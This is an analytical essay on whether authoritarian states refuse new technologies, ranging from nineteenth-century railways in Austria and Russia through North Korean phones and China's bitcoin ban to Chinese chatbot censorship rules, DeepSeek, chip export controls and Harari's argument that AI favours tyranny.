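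Klein (1964), in *Von den Anfängen des Eisenbahnbaues in Österreich*, a history of Austria's first railways, found that the Austrian emperor Francis I was well disposed towards the country's first steam line. He is usually said to have refused to allow it "lest revolution might come into the country", so that it had to wait until he died in 1835. According to *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, a short history of the monarchy's railways, he rejected the banker Salomon Rothschild's first application because he saw in it a danger to absolutism. In 1824, however, his government had licensed a horse-drawn railway to carry salt towards Bohemia. Carters and innkeepers fought the steam project because they feared for their living, and some engineers doubted that it would work. Metternich, the chancellor, who was famous across Europe for his hostility to revolution, protected the project at court.

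Klein also tells how Franz Riepl, the professor who had planned the line, tried to win Francis over shortly before the emperor's death. Riepl said he knew a way to bring the most distant peoples of the monarchy to the walls of the capital. Francis, who distrusted innovators, asked what it was. "Railways, railways, Your Majesty," Riepl replied. This might have alarmed an emperor afraid of revolution. Francis may have refused at first and changed his mind later, which would reconcile the two accounts, but the licence of 1824 makes a lasting refusal on principle unlikely.

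Rothschild received his licence within a year of the emperor's death. The first steam trains ran in November 1837 and reached Brno in 1839. The police worried about keeping track of people, so at first each passenger had to collect a permit the day before travelling, have it stamped at the destination and hand it back on returning to Vienna. When the state later allowed a large station in the east of the city, it insisted that the building be low, so that the guns of the nearby arsenal would have a clear line of fire to the centre in an uprising. In 1841 the government decided to build four trunk lines at its own expense, and by 1846 Austria had 1,367 kilometres of track, according to *Into an Uncertain Future* (2009). France, with a similar population, had 1,459. The Austrian government had been building railways for years before the revolution of 1848, from which Acemoglu and Robinson date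 the end of Austria's resistance to industry.

In Russia, Nicholas I wanted a railway from St Petersburg to Moscow, but all his ministers opposed it, according to Levin's *The First Main Line in Russia* (2021). The finance minister, Kankrin, thought that even a line to Kazan was several centuries too early. He objected that locomotives would burn up Russia's forests because the country lacked coal, that importing rails would drain money abroad, and that moving troops would take a huge number of wagons with no use in peacetime. Nicholas overruled the ministers in January 1842. He also decided that the state would pay for and own the line, and he put his heir, the future Alexander II, in charge of the railway committee.

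Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway in Nicholas's reign, from 1825 to 1855. It built at least three, including a short line from the capital to the tsar's summer palace, opened in 1837, and one from Warsaw to the Austrian frontier. According to RailStaff's *History of Russian Railways* (2015), the tsar approved the Warsaw line for military reasons, and its first use was to carry troops to crush an uprising in Hungary, although railways were supposed to bring revolution.

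Even so, the three lines came to only about 1,000 kilometres in the largest country in the world. Historians whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite believe that the state deliberately held industry back because it feared that factories would gather rebellious workers in the cities and railways would let them move about. Kankrin's objections about cost are consistent with that motive. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II began a large programme of railway building. This supports the model's claim about foreign threats better than its claim about blocking. In both empires, a forecast that the state would hold back from building railways would have been right for a few years or decades, but not permanently.

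### North Korea, Myanmar and Cuba

North Korea comes closest to refusing technology as forecasters expected closed states to, but even there the result depends on the technology. A mobile network opened in Pyongyang in 2002. In 2004, a few weeks after an enormous explosion at Ryongchon railway station, the government banned mobile phones and confiscated handsets. Kim Jong Il's train had passed through the station hours before the explosion. Many people outside the country suspected that the leadership feared phones could set off a bomb, though the government did not explain the ban. A 2003 forecast that the regime would not tolerate mobile phones would have seemed correct at that point.

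Four years after banning mobile phones, the North Korean government accepted them in a form it could control. In December 2008 it opened a new network with an Egyptian company, Orascom. The network had a million subscribers by early 2012 and now probably has several million, in a country of about 26 million people. Ordinary subscribers cannot call abroad or reach the internet. Handsets block files that the state has not approved, and some take screenshots for inspectors to check. The state also earns money by selling the phones.

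North Korea has restricted the internet rather than refused it. Most North Koreans can use only a domestic network of approved sites, while a small number of officials, scientists and hackers have a real connection. The hackers are skilled. American investigators blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

Myanmar's generals limited phone ownership by keeping SIM cards expensive. In the 2000s a legal SIM card could cost more than $1,000, and as late as 2012 the country had only about seven mobile subscriptions per hundred people. Fear was not the only motive. Scarcity suited the security services, but it also gave officials something valuable to sell or hand out. Because of Western sanctions and a stagnant economy, the country lost little by restricting phones. When a military-backed government set out to attract foreign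 investment and reduce its dependence on China, it awarded licences to Norway's Telenor and Qatar's Ooredoo in 2013. They started selling SIM cards for about $1.50 the next year, and within about three years there were nearly as many subscriptions as people.

Myanmar's army seized power again in February 2021. It blocked Facebook, cut off mobile data for weeks and pressed operators to let it intercept calls and messages. Telenor, one of the operators, sold its business and left the country. But the generals did not return SIM cards to their old price of $1,000. They had no need to make phones scarce because they could filter traffic, listen to calls and shut down the network in rebel areas.

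Cuba is a harder case because its government could blame the American embargo, which did keep it off nearby undersea cables and dependent on slow satellite links. After a cable from Venezuela arrived in 2011, it was easier to tell whether the government was unable or unwilling to expand access. It left the cable largely idle for nearly two years. When it opened public internet centres in 2013, an hour online cost $4.50, around a fifth of a typical monthly state wage. By then, at least, the government was unwilling. Public Wi-Fi followed in 2015 and mobile internet in December 2018. In July 2021 videos of a protest in one town brought people onto the streets across the island, as sceptics in the government had feared. The authorities cut access for several days and then restored it. The state needs the foreign currency that Cubans abroad spend on topping up their relatives' phones.

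### Forty-eight hours in Afghanistan

The Taliban, who retook Kabul in 2021, took the more drastic step of banning fibre-optic internet. The governor's spokesman in Balkh province announced the ban on 16 September 2025, and ABC News' *Afghanistan internet partially restored after days of silence* (2025) traces it to an order from the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada. The stated purpose was to curb "evils". The cuts spread to other provinces after talks between the government and telecom operators failed, according to Internet Society's *Fibre disconnected in Afghanistan* (2025). United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025) records that some provinces soon made exceptions and reconnected government offices, consulates, banks and commercial centres.

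All of Afghanistan went offline at five in the afternoon on 29 September. People also lost phone calls and text messages because the mobile networks depended on the same fibre. Minutes before the cut, an official had told the news agency AFP that it would last "until further notice", according to Dawn's *Mobile and internet restored across Afghanistan*. Banks, airports and businesses closed.

Service returned after 48 hours, reportedly on the prime minister's orders. The government then denied that it had imposed a ban and blamed decaying cables, as The National's *Mobile and internet networks return to Afghanistan after nationwide shutdown* (2025) reported. The internet analyst Doug Madory had already told DW, the German broadcaster, that a technical failure could not explain the outage.

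Unlike the shutdowns that governments order during protests, this one had a moral purpose and no planned end. It is the closest any state has come in recent years to refusing the internet outright. The leadership had treated fibre as a channel for pornography but found that banks also depended on it, and the shutdown failed in two days.

Akhundzada has since chosen a narrower target, smartphones. In June 2026 the government told its employees to give them up or face dismissal and prison, and to be reachable only by phone call and email (South China Morning Post, *Afghan government workers face sack, jail after smartphone ban begins*, 2026). A local outlet reported that the communications ministry denied there was a ban (cited in The Express Tribune, *Afghanistan's Taliban government imposes smartphone ban on government officials*, 2026). By July the restrictions had reached hospitals and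 schools, and other Afghans feared they would be next (Faizi, *Taliban declares war on smartphones*, 2026).

Authoritarian rulers have good reason to worry about their own side. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, cites an estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. A ruler who fears leaks or plots among his officials can gain more from taking away their phones than from taking away the public's, and it does less harm to the economy. We can only guess whether Akhundzada reasoned this way.

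### Cryptocurrency in China

China shows that a rich and capable state can also refuse a technology. It closed domestic cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017, expelled bitcoin mining companies in the spring of 2021, and declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal on 24 September 2021. China had hosted most of the world's bitcoin mining in 2020, so the ban meant giving up its lead in the industry. Officials cited fraud, speculation and energy use. They put less stress on another motive, which was to stop people from using cryptocurrency to get around China's limits on moving money abroad.

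Meanwhile, the central bank was testing its own digital currency, the digital yuan, in several cities from 2020. Like cryptocurrency, it works through a phone, but the central bank issues it and can trace payments. Chinese consumers already had excellent mobile payments through Alipay and WeChat, so most lost little when bitcoin became illegal.

China has not fully enforced its bitcoin ban. Some mining resumed in secret within months, and people still trade through foreign platforms. But the policy has held for five years, and anyone who forecast in 2017 that Beijing would not tolerate private digital money was right. Forecasters should be more careful with the word "technology", because China refused bitcoin while promoting digital payment, and a prediction about one would have been misleading if applied to the other.

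### How much slower autocracies are

These cases come from a list of refusals, so they cannot show how often states refuse a technology or provide a good base rate for AI. Studies that compare all countries are more useful for this.

Helen Milner's *The Digital Divide* (2006), which used data on roughly 190 countries from 1991 to 2001, found that the internet spread faster in democracies than in autocracies, even after allowing for income and other economic and social differences. Milner argues that groups who expect to lose from the internet try to block it, and that this is easier where few people have a say in government. The finding also casts doubt on Kedzie's view that networks promoted democracy, since it suggests that part of the correlation he found between the two arose because democratic governments let networks grow.

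In the same year, Javier Corrales and Frank Westhoff compared the internet with television in *Information Technology Adoption and Political Regimes*. They found that authoritarian governments were less welcoming to the internet than to television, which a government can control from one building. They also found that richer and more market-oriented autocracies restricted the internet less, which fits the idea that rulers give way when a ban would cost them a lot.

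Later work found a similar pattern within countries, where a government can connect the capital and its supporters before everyone else. *Digital Discrimination*, a 2016 paper in *Science* by Nils Weidmann and colleagues, reported that ethnic groups excluded from political power had less internet access than groups that shared in it, and that neither wealth nor geography could explain the gap.

Rød and Weidmann found that strict regimes were keener to introduce the internet, which seems to contradict this. But they compared autocracies with one another, whereas Milner compared autocracies with democracies. Autocracies as a group could lag while the most controlling among them move early because they trust their censors.

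These studies found that autocracies delayed adopting the internet, which is much weaker than refusing it, and the difference matters when scoring forecasts. Several of the autocracies that filtered the internet in the 1990s and 2000s, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, now have almost everyone online. A 1995 forecast that autocracies would adopt the internet more slowly than democracies was right, but a forecast that they would keep it out was wrong nearly everywhere, with North Korea the main exception.

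### What lasting refusals have in common

The table shows how the main cases rate on the conditions that seem to matter. The ratings are rough judgements, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| What the state refused or held back | Economic gain given up | Military use | Control without a ban | Pressure from rivals | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam railways, Austria | Large | High | Good | Strong | A few years |
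| Mobile phones, North Korea | Moderate | Low | Good, once the state altered them | Weak | Four years |
| Public internet, North Korea | Small in a closed economy | Low, since the state has its own access | Poor | Weak | Still in force |
| Affordable mobile phones, Myanmar | Small at first, then large | Low | Fair | Moderate | Until 2014 |
| Mobile internet, Cuba | Moderate | Low | Fair | Weak | Until 2018 |
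| Internet, Afghanistan | Large | Low | Fair | Weak | Two days |
| Cryptocurrency trading, China | Small | Low | Poor | Weak | In force since 2021 |

The two refusals that hold up are North Korea's refusal of the internet and China's refusal of bitcoin. In both cases the state gave up little and had no good way to make the technology safe. North Korea could build a phone that only calls other North Koreans, but it cannot easily restrict the internet in the same way. The regime depends on its people not knowing how South Koreans live, and they would find out through a filter that leaked as much as China's. China could not bring bitcoin under the central bank's supervision, because bitcoin's design leaves nobody in charge of it. *The political reception of innovations* (Frieden and Silve, 2020) models how established elites respond to new ideas and technologies. Its deciding features include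 whether people can easily copy an innovation, whether they can conceal it, and whether it competes with the elite's own income. Bitcoin has all three features, whereas a railway is hard to copy, easy to see and easy to tax.

The economic gain from the same technology can change over time. Phones were worth little to Myanmar's generals while foreign companies stayed away, but became very valuable once the generals wanted to attract those companies. In Afghanistan, the gain had grown large without the leadership noticing, because banks and airports had come to rely on a network that the leaders thought of as entertainment. Refusal is therefore easiest before people depend on the technology, so forecasts of refusal are most likely to be right early on. A ban that has lasted five years is also weak evidence that it will last twenty.

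Rivalry pushes a state to adopt only the technologies that affect its strength. North Korea faces American troops and a hostile, far richer neighbour, so by Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning it should be desperate to modernise. It has modernised its military, building nuclear bombs, long-range missiles and a corps of hackers, but it can do this while farmers in Hamgyong have no internet. Russia in 1856 could not separate military from civilian modernisation so easily, because its army needed railways, which could also carry everyone else.

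## Chatbots in China since 2022

Chatbots looked almost as hard to supervise as bitcoin, but the potential gains for China were far larger. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a *large language model*, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Engineers do not write such a system's answers, so censors cannot read them in advance. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Over the next few months, several observers abroad predicted that China's own chatbots would remain weak, because a good one would sooner or later produce something the Communist Party would not tolerate.

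### Two reasons to expect weak chatbots

In the spring of 2023, a writer using the name Eva_B made the boldest prediction in an online essay. Eva_B argued that the United States and China were not racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, because China had "neither the resources nor any interest". The later post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* lists that sentence among the bad predictions on the subject.

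Eva_B attributed the lack of interest to politics. On this account, the party wants above all to stay in power and keep the country calm, and nobody knows how to stop a language model from ever producing a particular phrase or touching a particular subject. Any powerful model will therefore eventually mention something like the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, and the Chinese government punishes companies for what appears on their services. Eva_B thought that either companies would keep their models weak and restrict access, or one of them would release a strong model, cause a scandal and see the government shut it down. Baidu, China's main search company, seemed to have chosen caution. In March 2023 it had introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with recorded clips instead of a live demonstration.

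The lack of resources was mostly a lack of chips. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced processors. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the best ones and the machines for making them, and the Netherlands and Japan soon restricted the machines too. China had tried and failed since the 1990s to build a chip industry that could compete with the leaders. Eva_B expected the gap in computing power to keep growing.

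Censorship and a shortage of chips are both reasons to expect weak Chinese models, but they lead to different forecasts. If fear of the censors holds Chinese companies back, their models should stay weak even when the companies have plenty of chips. If the shortage of chips is the problem, their models would still lag even if China abolished censorship. Neither forecast included a date by which it should come true.

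Others made milder versions of the argument. In the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued that Americans could regulate AI without losing to China. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Of the Chinese models they had studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese chips. They compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did.

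Toner, Xiao and Ding also thought censorship worsened the lag. Companies had only crude ways to restrict a model, so caution made it less useful, and Chinese companies had more to fear from a mistake than American ones did. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989. But the three allowed that Chinese AI might "turn a corner", and forecast only that China was not about to surge ahead.

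China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, said in March 2023 that China would have to wait for results like ChatGPT's, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*. On an online forum, a poster called DMMF gave several reasons to doubt that China would build AGI if Western companies stopped, including the trouble that powerful AI might cause the Communist Party.

### The draft rules and the final ones

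On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and accepted comments until 10 May. On 10 July the regulator and six other agencies issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 August. The table compares DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the draft with the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

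| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | People who research, develop or use generative AI products, and those who serve the public | Only those who serve the public in mainland China |
| Political content | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" and contain no subversion, separatism or threat to social order | Almost the same list, with harm to the nation's image added |
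| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take steps to improve those qualities |
| Forbidden output | Providers must filter it and retrain the model within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline for retraining |
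| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real names | Required | No clause |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No clause |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension, and penalties under other laws |
| Foreign services | No clause | The regulator can have them blocked |

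The government kept the political demands and dropped or softened most of the technical ones that companies could not have met. It also promised "tolerant and cautious" regulation and support for domestic chips and shared training data. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng think that comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime influenced the changes. They had reported in June, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023), that seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the security assessment to services that could really sway the public, and the final rules did so.

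Some of the deletions made less difference than they seem to. The Library of Congress (2023) noted that the final rules dropped the real-name clause, but Chinese chatbots commonly ask for a phone number, often a mainland Chinese one, and the state ties those numbers to identity cards. The final rules also dropped the ban on profiling users, which made them harsher for the public and easier for companies and the police.

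Eva_B wrote most of the essay before the draft rules appeared, then cited them as confirmation. The draft banned subversive output, and Eva_B concluded that it would prohibit powerful models altogether because any of them might eventually produce such output. But the draft also required companies to filter forbidden content after a model produced it and to retrain the model within three months. That requirement would have been unnecessary if the rules banned every model capable of producing forbidden content.

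DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* was more careful, though several contributors also expected the rules to hold companies back. Helen Toner thought the demand for accurate and diverse training data would probably make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble datasets as large as their rivals'. Kimball Chen pointed out that models learn patterns in text, not which statements are true, so a literal demand for accuracy would be a heavy burden. Rogier Creemers, of Leiden University, expected Chinese services to become more specialised, since Baidu was signing up makers of cars and household goods, and people rarely ask such products for political opinions. Paul Triolo, who had watched the censors since the 1990s, thought keyword filtering would fail with chatbots, so regulators would push companies to train their models to be politically acceptable.

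Toner's prediction about data depended on a clause that the government then weakened. Sun and Zeng had warned in June that the draft might change, and argued that Beijing's recent crackdown on technology companies was better seen as steering the industry than as blocking it. They also noted that other ministries had the job of promoting AI. The agencies that joined the regulator in issuing the final rules included those responsible for science, industry and economic planning.

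### How a company makes a chatbot acceptable

In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published detailed instructions for companies. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists 31 risks. Eight, which include subversion, separatism and pornography, concern "socialist core values"; nine concern discrimination; and the rest concern business ethics, the rights of individuals and unreliable answers. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and several AI start-ups helped to draft the document.

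A company first samples each source of training text, such as a website, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the text, it checks again, then filters what remains using keywords, classification software and manual review. It may not use information that the state blocks, and it may use foreign text only if mixed with a reasonable amount of Chinese text.

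Filtering cannot remove everything, and a model can combine harmless facts into a forbidden conclusion. The company therefore fine-tunes the model, adjusting it after the main training. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Under the TC260 rules, the raters must have training in the 31 risks, and a second person must approve each item of safety data.

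The company then tests the model. It must keep at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it should update weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, which it should update monthly. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It samples these and the training data, and the results must reach fixed pass marks.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
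|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by keyword and software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of them |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

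The last test is the most surprising if one expects censors to want silence, because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot that refused to answer whenever a user mentioned politics would fail, so companies have to train it to give acceptable answers, which is harder than training it to refuse.

China's chatbot rules tolerate some forbidden answers, although Eva_B's political argument assumed that one forbidden sentence would be fatal. Under the TC260 rules, a model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 risky questions and still pass, and the test measures the model's raw output, before any filtering. If a model gave a bad answer to 10 percent of risky questions and a filter caught nine out of ten of those answers, users would see a bad answer to only 1 percent of such questions, and most users ask few of them. The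 Great Firewall similarly lets some forbidden material through.

Once the model passes, the company sends its results to the regulator. Three managers, including the company's legal representative, must sign the assessment, so that somebody is personally answerable for it. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment as finding that specialised teams from the regulator then test the chatbots, especially on political questions. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, according to Sun and Zeng, and 238 services completed the process in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611, with another 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

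As a final safeguard, the company scans what people type into the chatbot, and must suspend service to anyone who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. To see how this works in practice, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They repeated each test five times and intercepted the traffic between the chatbots and their own computer.

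Researchers who tested five chatbots in China found that companies blocked some questions on arrival, some during the web search that the chatbot runs before answering, and some after it had begun to answer. Companies blocked questions on arrival very consistently, but they blocked answers less consistently. In some cases the company's server sent almost the whole answer to the user's computer before the website replaced it with an error message. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) records that programmers who connected their own software to DeepSeek, one of the five, received only the words "Content Exists Risk" for some sensitive topics.

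The party has left the work and cost of censorship to the companies, as it did with websites. In November 2025 a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), replaced the TC260 document and kept the 90 percent pass mark. The American researchers who published the English translation doubt that the government can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

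### How often Chinese chatbots refuse

Jennifer Pan, who had worked with Gary King on the study of deleted blog posts, and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They tested most of the models in 2023 and two in 2025.

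When asked questions in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some invented facts. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models.

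Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether Chinese models refuse more because their developers train them on already censored text. The models refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two countries' models also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove the cause.

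Other tests show how much Chinese companies' models differ in what they refuse to answer. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts chosen to trigger censorship, most of them about Tiananmen. The researchers ran the model without a company's filters, and a model that does not refuse may still repeat the official line. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about foreign ones, but that Baidu's chatbot showed no clear pattern. In some apparent refusals, the model only replied that it had never heard of the person.

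Propaganda can get into a model without a censor's help. According to Fortune (2026), a study in Nature found that several American models, including versions of Claude and GPT-4, could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media between 3 and nearly 10 percent of the time.

### What censorship costs in ability

The evidence suggests that censorship harms a model less than Eva_B, Toner, Xiao and Ding expected, and mostly on topics close to the forbidden ones rather than in general. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's best model to answer questions it had refused. The company reported that the new version performed about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning, so the censorship had apparently not weakened those abilities.

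However, the political training can affect other work. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that about 19 percent of the code the same DeepSeek model wrote in ordinary tests had security flaws. When the researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27 percent, although Tibet had nothing to do with the programming. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had done this on purpose. More likely, training a model to treat certain words as trouble also changes how it behaves when they appear in a harmless request.

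This drawback is small because few programmers mention Tibet in their prompts. A company also pays people to write test questions, rate answers and update keyword lists. The need for such staff gives an advantage to large, established companies, which had paid for them for years, but it did not keep new firms out.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2023, released the models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers. Pan and Xu write that it matched the most advanced American models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek charged programmers $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. Within weeks DeepSeek's app topped the American download charts. American Affairs cites the release as a time when Chinese AI surprised the United States.

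R1 had all the features that Eva_B thought would lead to a scandal and a shutdown. It was powerful, open to the public and famous, and people worldwide were trying to make it talk about Tiananmen. The government did not shut it down. In February 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the business leaders Xi Jinping received in Beijing. DeepSeek also joined the organisations drafting the new national standard, which the government issued that April.

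The government has punished some companies, though none with a leading model. In February 2023 a small chatbot called ChatYuan went offline within days of its launch, after users shared answers that departed from the official line on the economy and the war in Ukraine. Ablove and colleagues mention two services that reportedly had to close in July 2023 for not meeting legal requirements. In October 2023 parents found an essay critical of Mao Zedong on a study tablet made by iFlytek, a large AI company, and its shares fell by a tenth in a day. iFlytek blamed a supplier, removed the essay and punished the staff responsible. Four months later it was listed among the companies that had helped draft the TC260 rules. The state treated iFlytek's mistake as a fault to correct, though Eva_B was right that political mistakes would happen and cause alarm.

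DeepSeek published the trained parameters of both models, which makes them *open-weight models* that anyone with the hardware can run and alter. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies do the same, and in late 2026 the best open-weight models in the world are Chinese. The final rules of 2023 cover only services for the public in mainland China. Users abroad can run the models without the companies' filters and train away their refusals, as Perplexity did. A government so wary of uncensored speech might have been expected to forbid open release for this reason, but uncensored copies abroad are little threat to the party at home.

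In December 2026 the best publicly available American models are still months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The gap between the laboratories may be longer, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. The research group Epoch AI estimated around the beginning of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

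### Chips and copying

Nvidia slowed the H800 chip's data exchange with other chips so that it could legally sell the H800 to China. The slowdown matters most for large models that engineers have to spread over many chips. Eva_B thought it would prevent Chinese companies from training models much larger than those of early 2023.

The chip restrictions limited how much computing DeepSeek could use, but its engineers found ways to get more out of the 2,048 H800 chips on which they trained V3. They divided the model into many specialised parts, so that only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, and rewrote software to make better use of the slow connections between the chips. V3 probably took less computing than OpenAI's GPT-4 had two years earlier, yet performed better on many tests.

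Efficiency is one explanation for China's progress. American officials also point to *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A company can send the stronger model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which costs much less than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

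Well-placed people disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese developers narrow the gap. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official considered it the main reason, while two people who knew the developers called it one of several. Both sides have a motive, since the official was defending a policy and the other two were defending the developers. Distillation fits a steady lag, because a company that learns from its rival's published models can come close to them but will struggle to get ahead. It does not explain how DeepSeek trained V3 so cheaply. If the American official is right, Toner, Xiao and Ding's comparison of Chinese developers to a cyclist in a slipstream was accurate, but the developers kept up much better than they expected.

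Chinese companies have also used chips they do not own. Toner, Xiao and Ding noted in 2023 that Chinese researchers could legally rent advanced American chips from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Data centres outside China later became an important way around the export controls. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

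That estimate comes from people with an interest in the outcome, and the new rule is only weeks old. Still, the estimate is stronger evidence for the importance of chips than anything available in 2023, because it describes what a leading company would have to give up. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027 while censorship stays the same, chips will be the likely reason. If the lag does not grow, Chinese companies have either found other chips or need fewer than American officials think.

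### Scores for politics and chips

| Forecast | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eva_B, 2023: political control will keep Chinese models weak or lead to the closure of a strong one | Strong models passed the censors' tests and stayed open | Wrong |
| Eva_B, 2023: China has too few chips to compete, and the gap in computing power will grow | Chips remained scarce, but the models were only months behind | Right about the shortage, wrong so far about its effect |
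| Wang Zhigang, March 2023: China must wait for results like ChatGPT's | It had comparable models within two years | Right |
| Toner, April 2023: rules on training data will probably leave Chinese developers short of it | The government weakened the rules first | Untestable |
| Triolo, April 2023: keyword filters will fail with chatbots, so regulators will push companies to align their models politically | Companies did align their models, but kept the filters too | Right about alignment, wrong about keywords |
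| Creemers, April 2023: Chinese services will become more specialised | General chatbots spread to hundreds of millions of people | Mostly wrong |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023: China is not about to surge ahead | American models still lead | Right |

Chinese models are still weaker than American ones, which was one of the two outcomes in Eva_B's essay. But the essay compared Ernie Bot to GPT-3, a model then nearly three years old, and predicted that Chinese chatbots could not compete directly with American ones. DeepSeek later competed with them in the American market. The remaining lag also seems to come from limited access to chips, since it affects abilities such as programming that have little to do with politics, while the refusals are concentrated on political questions.

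China blocked ChatGPT within three months of its launch, before many people depended on it. Chinese companies soon offered their own chatbots, which China adopted with controls. It had similarly refused bitcoin while promoting digital payment. A forecast in early 2023 that Beijing would not allow ChatGPT would have been correct, but the block did not mean that Beijing was afraid of the technology, since it was already writing the rules under which Chinese companies could sell chatbots.

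## The opposite forecast, that AI makes dictatorships secure

By 2018 the Communist Party had put most of China online and was still in power. Many observers now predicted that artificial intelligence would make dictatorships more secure, the reverse of what Reagan and Clinton had expected. Chatbots as capable as ChatGPT did not exist yet, so these observers were thinking mainly of software that recognises faces, sorts messages and predicts behaviour. Such software relies on *machine learning*, in which a program finds patterns in large numbers of examples.

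### Harari and his critics

The best-known version is *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari treated democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships collect both in one place. In the twentieth century nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough, and Harari thought this was one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States.

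Machine learning could change this because it usually works better with more examples. Harari argued that a government that puts everything about a billion people into one database will develop better algorithms than a country that respects privacy and has partial information on a million. He thought a state that required all its citizens to share their DNA and medical records would have an immense advantage in medical research. The urge to concentrate information, once the main handicap of authoritarian regimes, might in his view become "their decisive advantage".

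Harari also expected AI to tighten control. He imagined a future North Korea in which everyone wore a bracelet that measured blood pressure and brain activity, and anyone whose readings showed anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in a labour camp the next day. This forecast is separate from the one about efficiency, since a dictatorship can be secure and poor, as North Korea is now.

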